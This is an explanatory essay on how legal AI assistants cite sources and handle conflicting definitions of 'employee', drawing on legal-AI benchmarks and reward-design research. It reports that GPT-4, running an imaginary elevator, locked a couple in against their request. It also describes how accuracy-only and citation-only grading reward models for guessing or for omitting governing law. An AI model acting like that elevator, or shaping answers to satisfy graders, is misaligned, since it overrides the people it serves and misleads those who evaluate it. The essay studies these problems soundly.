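When an assistant tells the Sacramento driver "You are an employee under California wage law," the driver may want to check this before claiming overtime, and the courier company's lawyer certainly will. A citation lets both of them read the law themselves. When sources disagree, the assistant also has to explain why one outweighs another. A driver who opens California's Labor Code and the federal Labor Department's fact sheet will see two official documents with different tests, and may not know which one decides the claim.

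### What a citation should include

A link to "the California Labor Code" does neither job, because the code is very long and defines "employee" in more than one place. A better citation would be:

> California Labor Code, section 2775(b)(1)(B), as in force in October 2026, binds California courts. It requires the company to prove that your work is "outside the usual course of the hiring entity's business".

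The table shows what each part of it does.

| Element | In this case | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact provision | Section 2775(b)(1)(B) | The driver finds section 3351, which defines "employee" for workers' compensation |
| Place | California | The driver reads New Jersey's ABC test, which gives companies another way to pass part B |
| Date in force | October 2026 | The driver relies on a rule that has ended or hasn't started |
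| Legal weight | Binding | The fact sheet looks as authoritative as the statute |
| Claim it supports | The company must pass part B | One citation seems to support a whole paragraph |

The date matters even when the reader checks the official code, because legislatures often leave expired rules in place. Afane and colleagues found that Michigan's code still contains a method for calculating unemployment benefits that applies only to benefit years that began before October 2000. The research tool STARA answered that Michigan "uses" this method, although the passage it quoted included the cutoff date.

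An assistant can often support its claims about legal weight by quoting the documents. If it quotes the fact sheet's disclaimer and section 2775's scope clause, the driver can partly check the ranking.

The assistant should give the Arizona driver a citation for each reading of the federal factors, with its date and a note that the reading binds no court. No document records the absence of a ruling, so the assistant can support its claim that no binding ruling settles the dispute by saying where it looked, such as the decisions of the Supreme Court and the Ninth Circuit.

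### False, misgrounded and beside the point

The best-known citation error is citing a source that doesn't exist. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, recounts how a federal judge in Manhattan punished two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT made up. Such filings are still increasing. Demir cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Anyone can detect this kind of error by looking for the source.

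Misgrounding means citing a real source for something it does not say. An assistant would do this if it cited section 2775 for the claim that drivers who choose their own hours are contractors. The link works, so the driver has to read the section to notice the problem.

A citation can also be accurate but point to a source that doesn't govern the question. The federal tax regulation does use a control test, but that test doesn't decide a California overtime claim. The driver could read the whole regulation without finding the mistake, because it doesn't mention the California statute that the answer left out.

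*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divides errors about legal authority into four categories. The study is of Chinese law, so the last column adds equivalents for the driver.

| Category | Example in Chinese law | Equivalent for the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Source fabrication | Citing Article 1300 of the Civil Code, which has 1,260 articles | Citing a Labor Code section that doesn't exist |
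| Citation–content misapplication | Citing an article on marital property as the rule on marital debts | Citing section 2775 for the federal control test |
| Hierarchy error | Using a local regulation to override a higher-ranking statute | Using the fact sheet to override section 2775 |
| Granularity error | Citing the right article but the wrong paragraph | Citing part A for the words of part B |

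The categories don't quite match the three failures above. Misapplication covers both misgrounding and citing a real source that doesn't apply to the case. Hierarchy errors include mistakes about territory, such as using New Jersey's test in California.

Zhou and colleagues gave 3,414 questions to 18 legal agents, systems that search for documents and use other tools over several steps. Another model checked each attempt for 27 kinds of error, including the four in the table. Even the best agent, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro, made at least one error in 89% of its attempts. On average, 68% of the attempts that answered an objective question correctly still contained a legal error in the reasoning.

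These figures make the agents look worse than they would on ordinary questions. The questions with fixed answers included only those that six other models had failed on all four tries. Any single error also counted against an attempt, so the 89% doesn't show how often agents confused the rank of sources.

The study does suggest what tends to accompany that confusion. The researchers measured how often two kinds of error occur together, compared with chance:

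lift = share of attempts with both errors ÷ (share with the first × share with the second)

Hierarchy errors occurred alongside a type of error that includes confusing the prevailing view of a legal question with a minority view about seven times as often as chance would predict (a lift of 7.07). An assistant that misjudges the rank of its sources may therefore also misreport which side of a dispute is stronger. The patterns could differ in American law, and Zhou and colleagues note that their categories may not capture mistakes about which precedents bind a court.

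### Commercial research tools

Some vendors of paid legal research tools that search professional databases have advertised them as free of hallucinations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *Hallucination-Free?* on three products: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They wrote or collected 202 queries and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't pick questions the tools were known to fail. The set included 80 general research questions, 70 about a particular place or time, 30 about simple facts such as a judge's name, and 22 that contained a false assumption.

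Magesh and colleagues graded every answer by hand, first for correctness and then for its citations. For example, the statement that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage is grounded if it cites *Obergefell*, the decision that established the right, ungrounded if it cites nothing, and misgrounded if it cites *Miranda*, a case about police questioning. They also use "misgrounded" for citing a source that doesn't apply, which is broader than the usual meaning. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded, so a true statement with a bad citation counted too.

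By this definition, the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, and Westlaw had the highest rate. Westlaw was accurate on 42% of queries, compared with 65% for Lexis+ AI and about 20% for Practical Law. Practical Law's hallucination rate was near the bottom of the range partly because it gave incomplete answers to 62% of queries.

Some of the errors were about which authority controls. One query was about what a worker must prove in a retaliation claim under the federal family leave law in the Eleventh Circuit, which covers three southeastern states. Lexis+ AI answered that the appeals court had not settled the question and cited rulings on both sides. All the rulings were real, but one was the Eleventh Circuit's own and controlled the question, while those on the other side were older and came from lower courts. A lawyer who checked only that the cases existed would not have noticed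 that the tool had presented settled law as unsettled.

Another Westlaw answer included the claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the U.S. Supreme Court on a point of federal law, which no state court can do. Some answers also gave a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system generated the answer first and then left out any citation its database had flagged as bad law. Such a filter would leave the false statement in the answer without the citation that could warn readers about it.

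Sources that didn't apply contributed to 38% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, 34% of Practical Law's and 23% of Westlaw's. The queries were deliberately hard, so the overall hallucination rates don't measure how often a lawyer would encounter an error in everyday work.

### What newer tests show

Magesh and colleagues ran their queries between March and May 2024, and the products have since changed. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study doesn't cover Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, or Westlaw's CoCounsel product, released that August. In April 2026 a federal appeals court found mistakes in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?*. A case like this shows that the newer tools can fail, but not how often they do.

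Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested ChatGPT, three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and a group of lawyers working without AI on 200 research questions from law firms. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The specialist products averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored 6 points higher for the quality of their sources. Overall, the four AI products scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%.

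Those results are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about the driver's problem, because most questions included an instruction such as "Search California primary law" that specified where to look. On the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, scores were 14 points lower on average. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, and at least one participant is a Vals AI customer. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were missing.

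In a study published in March 2026, Afane and colleagues tested the market leaders, Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI, and both did poorly on state unemployment law. One of Westlaw AI's errors was to list 41 states as defining "employer" differently from federal law, when those states had copied the federal thresholds for how much an employer pays and for how many weeks. Lexis+ AI changed 12 of 24 answers when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all of them at once.

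These studies measure different things, so they can't show whether the 17% to 33% range has improved. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes that independent evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the products change quickly.

### A perfect score without California's test

Researchers often score citations one sentence at a time. They split an answer into sentences, collect the passages that each sentence cites, and have a person or a model judge whether those passages fully support it. They then check whether each citation contributes to that support. This gives two scores:

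- citation recall = sentences fully supported by their citations ÷ all sentences
- citation precision = citations that help support their sentence ÷ all citations

Suppose the Sacramento driver, who chooses the days and the route, asks, "Am I an employee? I want to claim overtime for October." The assistant gives this three-sentence answer:

| Sentence | Source it cites | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
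| For federal tax, you are generally an employee if the company has the right to control how you do the work. | Federal tax regulation | Yes |
| The Labor Department also considers control, along with five other factors. | Fact Sheet 13 | Yes |
| The more control you have over the work, the more this factor points to your being a contractor. | The department's 2024 rule | Yes |

Recall and precision are both 3/3, but the driver would probably conclude that they are a contractor and drop a good claim, because the answer never mentions California's test. The grader compares each sentence only with the source it cites, so it doesn't check whether the answer should also have cited section 2775.

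Magesh and colleagues graded by hand partly for this reason. They explain that the cited document often didn't reveal the error, because the document had been replaced by a later case or didn't control the question. In computer science, "grounded" usually means faithful to the documents the search returned. The driver's answer is grounded in that sense, but a lawyer would call it wrong for this claim.

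A corrected answer starts with the law that governs:

> You are an employee for your October overtime claim. Section 2775(b)(1) of the California Labor Code, which was in force that month and binds California courts, makes you one unless the company proves three things. It can't prove one of them, that your work is "outside the usual course of the hiring entity's business", because delivering parcels is a courier company's usual business. You may also see a test based on who controls the work, which comes from the federal tax regulation and applies to your tax return, not this claim.

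This answer could score lower than the bad one because a strict grader could mark two of its statements as unsupported. No source states that this driver is an employee or what this company's usual business is, because those statements come from applying the law to the driver's facts. The bad answer would not get that penalty because it doesn't apply the law to the driver. An assistant that learned only from these scores might also leave the driver to reach a conclusion.

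A third score would catch the omission:

governing-source coverage = governing sources cited ÷ governing sources the question requires

The bad answer scores 0/1 and the corrected one scores 1/1. But an expert must first list the governing sources for each question. Law firms did this for Vals AI, whose graders gave full marks for sources only if an answer cited the listed ones. The graders could still give two points out of three for relevant law that a legislature had since amended or replaced. That is generous when the wrong version can reverse the answer, as in the driver's case.

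### When to cite a secondary source

An assistant shouldn't cite only a treatise or a law firm's website for what a statute requires if it can cite the statute itself. In the Vals AI test, one question covered the laws of all 50 states. Alexi summarized a secondary source instead of looking up each state's law, and its answer was incomplete.

Relying on any secondhand account, even a court ruling, carries a similar risk. Magesh and colleagues describe an answer in which Lexis+ AI took its legal standard for abortion restrictions from a later case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. Lexis correctly marked the cited case as good law, but the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022.

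A secondary source is more useful when the binding text leaves a question open. For the furniture shop's driver, a treatise might collect rulings on similar shops. For the Arizona driver, a law review article could support the claim that courts weigh the federal factors differently. The assistant should label such a source as persuasive and, where possible, cite the rulings it discusses. For a driver who finds legal wording hard to read, the assistant can also cite a plain-language guide after the statute.

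### Whether more citations help

Citations help experts who check them. Afane and colleagues could confirm the gaps in the Labor Department's survey because STARA cited a provision for each of its findings. The survey didn't cite the underlying laws, which made its omissions harder to find.

Extra citations also take time to check. Afane and colleagues describe a correct Westlaw answer about Alabama that added irrelevant provisions, which gave the reviewer more to read. In the 2024 test, Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and each additional claim was another chance for error. Magesh and colleagues warn that checking everything by hand could cancel out the time these tools are supposed to save.

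They also worry that a real citation can make a wrong answer look reliable, but they didn't test how readers respond. Villavicencio and colleagues found that people opened the supplied links less often when a diagram laid out the arguments, so a tidy presentation can discourage checking. None of these studies measured whether someone like the driver would open a link to section 2775 or notice if it led to the wrong test. So there is little evidence that more citations help ordinary readers, and some reason to fear that they mainly increase trust.

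Until someone tests this, an assistant would do better to cite one governing source for each important claim and quote the decisive words beside it. The driver can compare nine quoted words with section 2775 in a minute. That comparison won't reveal a statute the assistant missed, so the assistant should also say which state's law it searched.

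## How to test and train for this behaviour

An assistant can score well on legal questions and still handle conflicting definitions badly, because most legal benchmarks give each question one right answer. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) compares tests of professional knowledge and lists LegalBench (162 legal reasoning tasks) and LEXam (4,886 law exam questions) as grading against fixed answers. The tests built on court holdings, bar exams and European Union law also use fixed answers.

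A fixed answer key works for the Sacramento driver's overtime claim, which the ABC test settles, but not for the Arizona driver's. If the key is "contractor", an assistant that sets out both federal readings gets no credit, while one that guesses "contractor" gets full marks. Some test formats don't let the assistant explain a disagreement at all. In one of its tests, *ConflictScore* shows a model several web documents and tells it to reply with only the letter A or B.

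The test has to show whether the assistant changes its answer when there is a legal reason to. Adding a set of open questions would not be enough, because an assistant that always gives two readings would get them all right.

### Matched questions

A better test would ask nearly the same question several times and change only the reason the sources differ. Suppose every version begins with this message: "I choose my days and bid a price for each route, but I've carried parcels for one courier company for three years. Am I an employee?" The assistant gets the same documents each time: California's ABC test, the federal tax regulation, and the Labor Department's 2024 and 2026 readings of the wage statute. Only the details in the table change.

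| Place and purpose | Change to the documents | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sacramento, overtime for October | None | Employee under the ABC test, unless an exemption applies |
| Phoenix, overtime for October | None | Both federal readings, with the result still open |
| Phoenix, overtime for October | Add an invented Supreme Court ruling that puts control and the chance of profit first | Very likely a contractor |
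| Phoenix, federal tax return | None | Probably a contractor under the control test |
| Sacramento, overtime for October | Replace the ABC test with an irrelevant text of the same length | "I couldn't find California's rule" |

The invented ruling settles an open disagreement without changing any of the driver's facts. A model can't have learned about it in training, so it has to use the document. (The test must run without web search, or the assistant could discover that the ruling doesn't exist.)

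Graders would then count three faults separately. An assistant invents a conflict if it tells the Sacramento driver that the law is disputed. It hides a conflict if it presents one reading of the wage statute to the Phoenix driver as settled law. It chooses the wrong source if it uses the tax regulation to decide a California overtime claim, or answers from federal law when the ABC test is missing.

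A single average can make very different assistants look the same. In the invented figures below, each assistant answers 100 settled questions and 100 open ones, and each wrong answer counts once.

| | Invents a conflict | Hides a conflict | Chooses the wrong source | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 2 | 56 | 2 | 70% |
| Assistant B | 54 | 3 | 3 | 70% |
| Assistant C | 4 | 6 | 50 | 70% |

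Assistant A would be fairly safe for the Sacramento driver and would often mislead the Phoenix driver. Assistant B has the opposite fault. Assistant C is usually right about whether the law is settled but often picks the wrong law. A developer who saw only the 70% wouldn't know whether to train for more hedging, less hedging or better reading of sources.

The average also depends on the mix of questions. If 180 of the 200 questions were settled and the assistants made each error at the same rate as before, Assistant A would score about 92% and Assistant B about 50%. Composite scores have a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues combine correctness, conflict detection, conflict resolution and faithfulness to sources into one number. This makes it convenient to compare systems, but readers can't tell from the number which of the four went wrong.

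Scoring questions in pairs also helps. An assistant that always gives one definition can score 50% by getting every Sacramento question right and every Phoenix question wrong. If it has to answer both questions in a pair correctly to earn a point, it scores zero, as does an assistant that always gives two definitions.

The test should also use more than one prompt. *ConflictScore* has models write reports with a plain prompt, and again with one that tells them to hedge and to consider all perspectives if they exist. The second prompt might help the Phoenix driver and hurt the Sacramento driver, and matched questions would measure both effects. Each question also needs a date, because an answer key from December 2026 may be outdated once the Labor Department's new rule takes effect.

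### Where the questions could come from

Testing with one driver isn't enough, because a model could learn to give two readings whenever it sees "Phoenix". A developer would need hundreds of terms, which the U.S. Code can supply. Its title on agriculture alone had more than 1,800 definitions in 2024, according to *Transformer-Based Extraction of Statutory Definitions from the U.S. Code* (Hosabettu and Shah, 2025).

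Hosabettu and Shah built a system that finds these definitions automatically. It uses Legal-BERT, a small language model trained on legal text, to decide whether each paragraph contains a definition. The system then joins paragraphs that belong to the same definition, because an exception may appear further down. For example, the definition of "Hispanic-serving agricultural colleges and universities" excludes a group of older public universities in a separate subparagraph. Finally, the system extracts the defined term and its scope, such as "as used in this section". If a definition has no scope clause, the system infers the scope from the part of the code that contains the definition.

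In tests, 96.8% of the paragraphs the system flagged were definitions, and it found 98.9% of all definitions. Searching for stock phrases such as "the term X means" was slightly more precise but found only 68.4% of them.

A developer could search the output for terms with several definitions and write a matched pair of questions for each. For "employee" in the federal wage statute, the pair could ask whether the farmer's daughter who picks strawberries is an employee, first for the minimum wage and then for the man-day count. Both questions have a definite answer, so an assistant that reports a contradiction is wrong.

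A lawyer would still have to check the pairs. Hosabettu and Shah report no accuracy figure for scope, which matters most for these questions, and their system doesn't fully capture amendments or effective dates. The code also can't supply open disagreements like the one in Arizona, where the dispute is over how to apply the statute's single definition.

A measure of ambiguity could help find those. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, measure how much people disagree when they apply a rule to particular cases. Each person says whether the rule permits a case and whether it prohibits it, and the researchers combine the two replies into a judgment between 0 and 1. If *m* is the average judgment, then:

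disagreement on one case = 4*m*(1 − *m*)

The ambiguity score is the average disagreement over all the cases. To adapt this to part B, a developer could ask 30 lawyers whether various kinds of delivery fall outside a company's usual business. If 27 say no and three say yes about a courier company, *m* is 0.1 and the disagreement is 0.36. If they split evenly over the furniture shop with free delivery, the disagreement is 1.

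Thirty lawyers who each feel torn would also produce a score of 1. Dong and colleagues' formula distinguishes the two situations because one part measures each person's own uncertainty and another measures differences between people. But neither part shows whether a court has settled the matter. Ordinary readers might disagree sharply about "suffer or permit to work" even when a binding ruling decides the case. The measure can help identify texts to examine, but lawyers would have to decide which disagreements are open.

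Using lawyers for every rule would be expensive, so Dong and colleagues also tried simulated raters. GPT-5 invented cases and people with opposing outlooks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered as each person. They compared the simulated scores with human raters' scores on only one subject, 20 university speech policies, and found moderate agreement. The rank correlation was 0.48, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The scores can't be compared across studies that use different cases or raters.

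Asking a model directly how ambiguous a text is worked worse. Dong and colleagues wrote another 20 policies so that some would sound clear but divide people, and the models' direct ratings put them in nearly the reverse of the intended order. The test was designed to expose this weakness, so it doesn't show how often models would make the mistake with ordinary statutes. The result is still a good reason not to let a model decide alone which questions are open.

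### Scoring guides and model graders

Answers to matched questions are too varied for an answer key, but an expert can list what a good answer should contain. *PRBench*, from the data company Scale AI, does this for 500 legal tasks with 9,092 criteria, all written by people with law degrees. Each criterion has a weight from −10 to +10, and the negative ones describe faults, such as discussing a section of the tax code that doesn't apply. The score for an answer is:

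score = total weight of the criteria it meets ÷ total of the positive weights

The negative weights make this method useful for conflicting definitions, because the same content can earn points in one version of a question and lose them in another. Here is how a guide for the driver might look, with weights chosen for illustration:

| Criterion | Sacramento overtime | Phoenix overtime |
|---|---|---|
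| Decides the claim by the ABC test | +10 | −8 |
| Presents the two federal readings as both possible for this claim | −8 | +10 |
| Mentions that tax law may classify the driver differently | +2 | +2 |

The right answer to either question meets two criteria and scores 12/12. An assistant that tries to cover every possibility by always including all three things scores only 4/12 on both.

A second group of experts reviewed Akyürek and colleagues' criteria and agreed with 93.9% of them. When the study appeared in November 2025, the best model scored 0.50 on the full set of legal tasks and 0.37 on the harder half. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Web search had mixed effects on the harder half. OpenAI's o3 rose from 0.35 to 0.40, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 0.30 to 0.26, which the researchers attribute mainly to relying too much on outside sources.

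*PRBench* doesn't test the driver's problem directly. For legal tasks, its "Handling Uncertainty" category covers dealing with missing or unclear facts by stating assumptions, asking questions or describing alternatives. It doesn't cover sources that disagree about the law. The experts who wrote the questions were also encouraged to hint at the relevant place, so a model rarely has to notice that the place is missing.

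Akyürek and colleagues use a model to check each criterion because grading thousands of answers by hand would take too long. They measured how well several candidate models agreed with two experts on 101 finance and legal tasks, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini both scored about 0.60 with the experts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.54. The experts scored 0.59 with each other.

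A model can therefore do about as well as a second expert at this job, but the experts often disagreed. In the driver's case, the hardest judgments would probably be about tone. A careless grader could treat both "You are an employee, unless an exemption applies" and "you may be an employee, but sources differ" as hedging, although the first states a real condition and the second invents a conflict. The choice of grader can also change a study's conclusion. In Khatri and colleagues' study, two model graders gave different results on whether predicted categories helped.

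A grader will also repeat any mistakes in its scoring guide. If the expert who wrote the guide forgot the ABC test, the grader will give full marks to an answer that leaves it out. For a sample of questions, a second lawyer should work out the answer without seeing the guide.

### Penalties for guessing

Training often uses the same kinds of score as testing. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the kinds of answer that earn higher rewards more likely. If the reward favours the wrong kind of answer, the model learns to give that kind more often.

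Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that accuracy-only grading teaches models to guess. A right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so a model with even a 5% chance of being right scores better on average by answering. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. The tenth gave partial credit, but its grading guide could still put "I don't know" below a fair answer containing errors.

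They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. "I don't know" still earns 0. If an answer has a chance *q* of being right, its expected score is:

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *q* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper gives 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% likely to be right would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6 points, so it should decline to answer. At 75% it would average 0, and at 90% it would average 0.6. In the driver's case, this scoring would discourage a model from guessing that Proposition 22 covers expenses from October 2020 when it isn't sure of the date.

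Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues want to add them to the main benchmarks, because a separate test for made-up answers has little influence if all the others still reward guessing. They also want the threshold stated in the instructions. The ideal penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer does, but that harm depends on the user and the task, which is why Demir let each law firm set its own penalty for a wrong citation.

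Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't judge errors that depend on what the user meant but didn't write. If someone asks about phones but means landlines, an answer about cellphones isn't wrong based on the wording alone. The same problem arises when the Phoenix driver asks "Am I an employee?" without mentioning taxes or overtime. The scoring also has only three outcomes, and none obviously fits an answer that gives the driver two well-explained readings of the question.

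### Rewards for calibration

A penalty for guessing teaches a model when to stay silent. Another approach is to reward it for stating how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give 1 point for a correct answer and then subtract the Brier score:

reward = *y* − (*p* − *y*)²

As before, *p* is the stated confidence, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

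| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 10% | 0.19 | −0.01 |

A model could get a perfect Brier score by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence. The point for correctness removes that temptation. If an answer has a true chance *q* of being right, the expected reward works out as:

*q*² − (*p* − *q*)²

For a given answer, the model's average score is highest, at *q*², when its stated confidence, *p*, equals the answer's chance of being right, *q*. An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.64 on average if the model states 80%, and 0.60 if it states 100%. An answer with a 30% chance averages at most 0.09. The scoring therefore rewards the model for choosing the answer most likely to be right and for stating its confidence accurately.

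Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, much as a search might miss California's test. The table compares their reward with a reward for correctness alone.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other datasets |
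|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness alone | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The new reward made the model's confidence far more accurate, with almost no drop in correct answers. On the six unfamiliar datasets, rewarding correctness alone made calibration worse than it was before training. Prompting helped much less than changing the reward. Telling the model trained on correctness alone to analyze its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

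An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, and none of the datasets was about law. Damani and colleagues also found that the model could still assign high confidence to contradictory answers. For example, a driver might get "employee" with 80% confidence in one chat and "contractor" with 80% confidence in the next.

Both methods require knowing whether an answer is right. For the Phoenix driver, nobody can fill in *y* until a court rules. A developer who needs a value might use the Labor Department's 2026 reading, and the calibration reward would then teach the model to call the driver a contractor with high confidence. The training would look successful because the confidence would match the answer key, but the model would have learned to answer as if the sources agreed.

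### Questions with more than one valid answer

A developer could instead reward the model for describing the state of the law. Lawyers can't say who would win the Phoenix case, but they can check that no binding ruling settles it and list the readings a court could adopt. The developer can then grade the model's answers against that list.

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) developed a reward that could use such a list. Their model gives several answers at once, each with a confidence. Its reward is one point for each answer on the list of valid answers, minus the average Brier score across all its answers. In one example, a patient has a fever and is coughing up blood, and the model suggests tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%.

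The researchers compared training a model to give one answer with training it to give three, using a medical dataset where several diagnoses could be valid. Without the confidence part of the reward, training for three raised a score for covering valid diagnoses from 0.62 to 0.79, but the model's top answer was right 42% of the time instead of 50%. Asking the single-answer model for three diagnoses raised the coverage score to only 0.67. If the same tradeoff appeared in law, training for three would give the Phoenix driver a better answer and the Sacramento driver a worse one.

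Always asking for three answers would also force the model to pad its replies to both drivers. Puri and colleagues found another problem on questions that had one right answer but lacked some information. The model's confidence figures tended to add up to 100%, even though all of its answers were often wrong. An assistant whose search missed the ABC test might divide 100% between two federal tests, leaving no chance that a different law applies. To train for the driver's case, a developer would have to let the number of answers vary, subtract points for readings that no court could adopt, and accept "the governing source is missing" as an answer.

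Researchers have also trained models on conflicting documents. *ReCon* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) mixed questions whose documents contradict each other with questions whose documents contradict what the model learned earlier. The model tried each question five times, and training favored the better attempts. If all five attempts fail, none is better than the rest, so the model learns nothing from that question. One kind of conflict can therefore dominate the training while the model improves more slowly on the other.

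Ma and colleagues' method tracks how much the model is learning from each kind of question. When one kind falls behind, the method picks questions of that kind that the model recently failed and restarts a failed attempt from a point where the model's uncertainty suddenly rose. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on a benchmark of conflicting evidence, scored from 0 to 100 by how closely its answers match the correct ones.

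| Training | Documents contradict each other | Documents contradict the model's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds mixed | 78.4 | 74.2 |
| Contradictory documents first, then memory | 70.8 | 77.3 |
| Memory first, then contradictory documents | 79.7 | 69.2 |
| Mixed, with extra attempts at the lagging kind | 82.0 | 83.0 |

Training on one kind and then the other improved whichever came second and weakened the first. A developer who taught an assistant to give the governing definition and then to set out open disagreements could have the same problem. Mixing the two and tracking each fault separately during training would be safer.

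The reward in this study would be wrong for the Phoenix driver's case, though. Every question in the study has one correct answer, so the model earns its point by choosing one answer and gets nothing extra for reporting a disagreement between sources.

Whatever reward a developer chooses, the final test should use terms and states that were left out of training. Otherwise, the model might score well only because it has memorized which questions are open. Schuster and colleagues took a similar precaution when they trained a model to ignore repetition and tested it on different kinds of source.

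### Reading unclear rules consistently

Training should also aim to make an assistant read the same rule the same way each time. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) studied this with the rules that developers write for AI models in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. To illustrate the problem, they had GPT-4 operate an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. The model locked a couple in when they wanted to go to the lobby during an epidemic.

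He and colleagues took 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude and asked five open models to judge whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The researchers measured disagreement with entropy, which is 0 when all judges agree, about 0.41 when 11 of 12 agree, and 1 when they split evenly.

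They tried two remedies that legal systems also use. One was to tell all the models how to interpret a rule. They wrote 12 instructions based on the principles judges use to read statutes, including one to read narrowly and one to read broadly. They tested these instructions on 5,000 conversations, using the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. Models with no instruction disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on all five rules, but the instructions that helped with one rule didn't always help with another.

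The other remedy was to rewrite the rule, as an agency might clarify a vague statute. A small model proposed new wordings, and a larger one judged conversations under each of the 12 instructions. In one version, the researchers trained the small model with a reward that combined two things:

reward = (1 − *β*) × agreement among the 12 judgments + *β* × similarity to the original wording

The weight *β* discourages large changes. The best rewrites reduced disagreement on conversations that the small model hadn't seen. Entropy fell from 0.34 to 0.02 for a rule about minimizing long-term risks to humanity, and from 0.35 to 0.10 for one about respecting privacy, property and other rights.

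Rewriting a rule can produce agreement by changing what the rule requires. The original rule on torture required models to "discourage and oppose" it, while the revised one only required them not to "promote or condone" it. (One passage in the paper reverses the two versions.) A reply about a cake recipe plainly satisfies the revised rule, but people could argue over whether it satisfies the original. Most of the seven people who reviewed the selected rewrites saw no substantial change in meaning. Even so, He and colleagues warn that consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule still does what its author wanted.

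A developer can make an assistant's instructions clearer. For example, "Present legal disagreements fairly" is as vague as many of the 56 rules. A clearer version would be "If a binding source settles the question, give only its definition; otherwise, give each reading that a court could adopt." The developer could use the method to check whether different models apply the clearer version the same way.

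Telling a model how to interpret statutes is riskier. A model told to read every definition narrowly might consistently treat drivers as contractors under the federal wage statute, although Congress defined "employ" broadly. The model that He and colleagues trained rewrites rules rather than answering legal questions, so their results don't show how often this would happen. A developer who rewarded only agreement wouldn't notice the mistake. Five models that all called the Phoenix driver a contractor would have an entropy of 0, even though all of them would have hidden the conflict on the matched questions.
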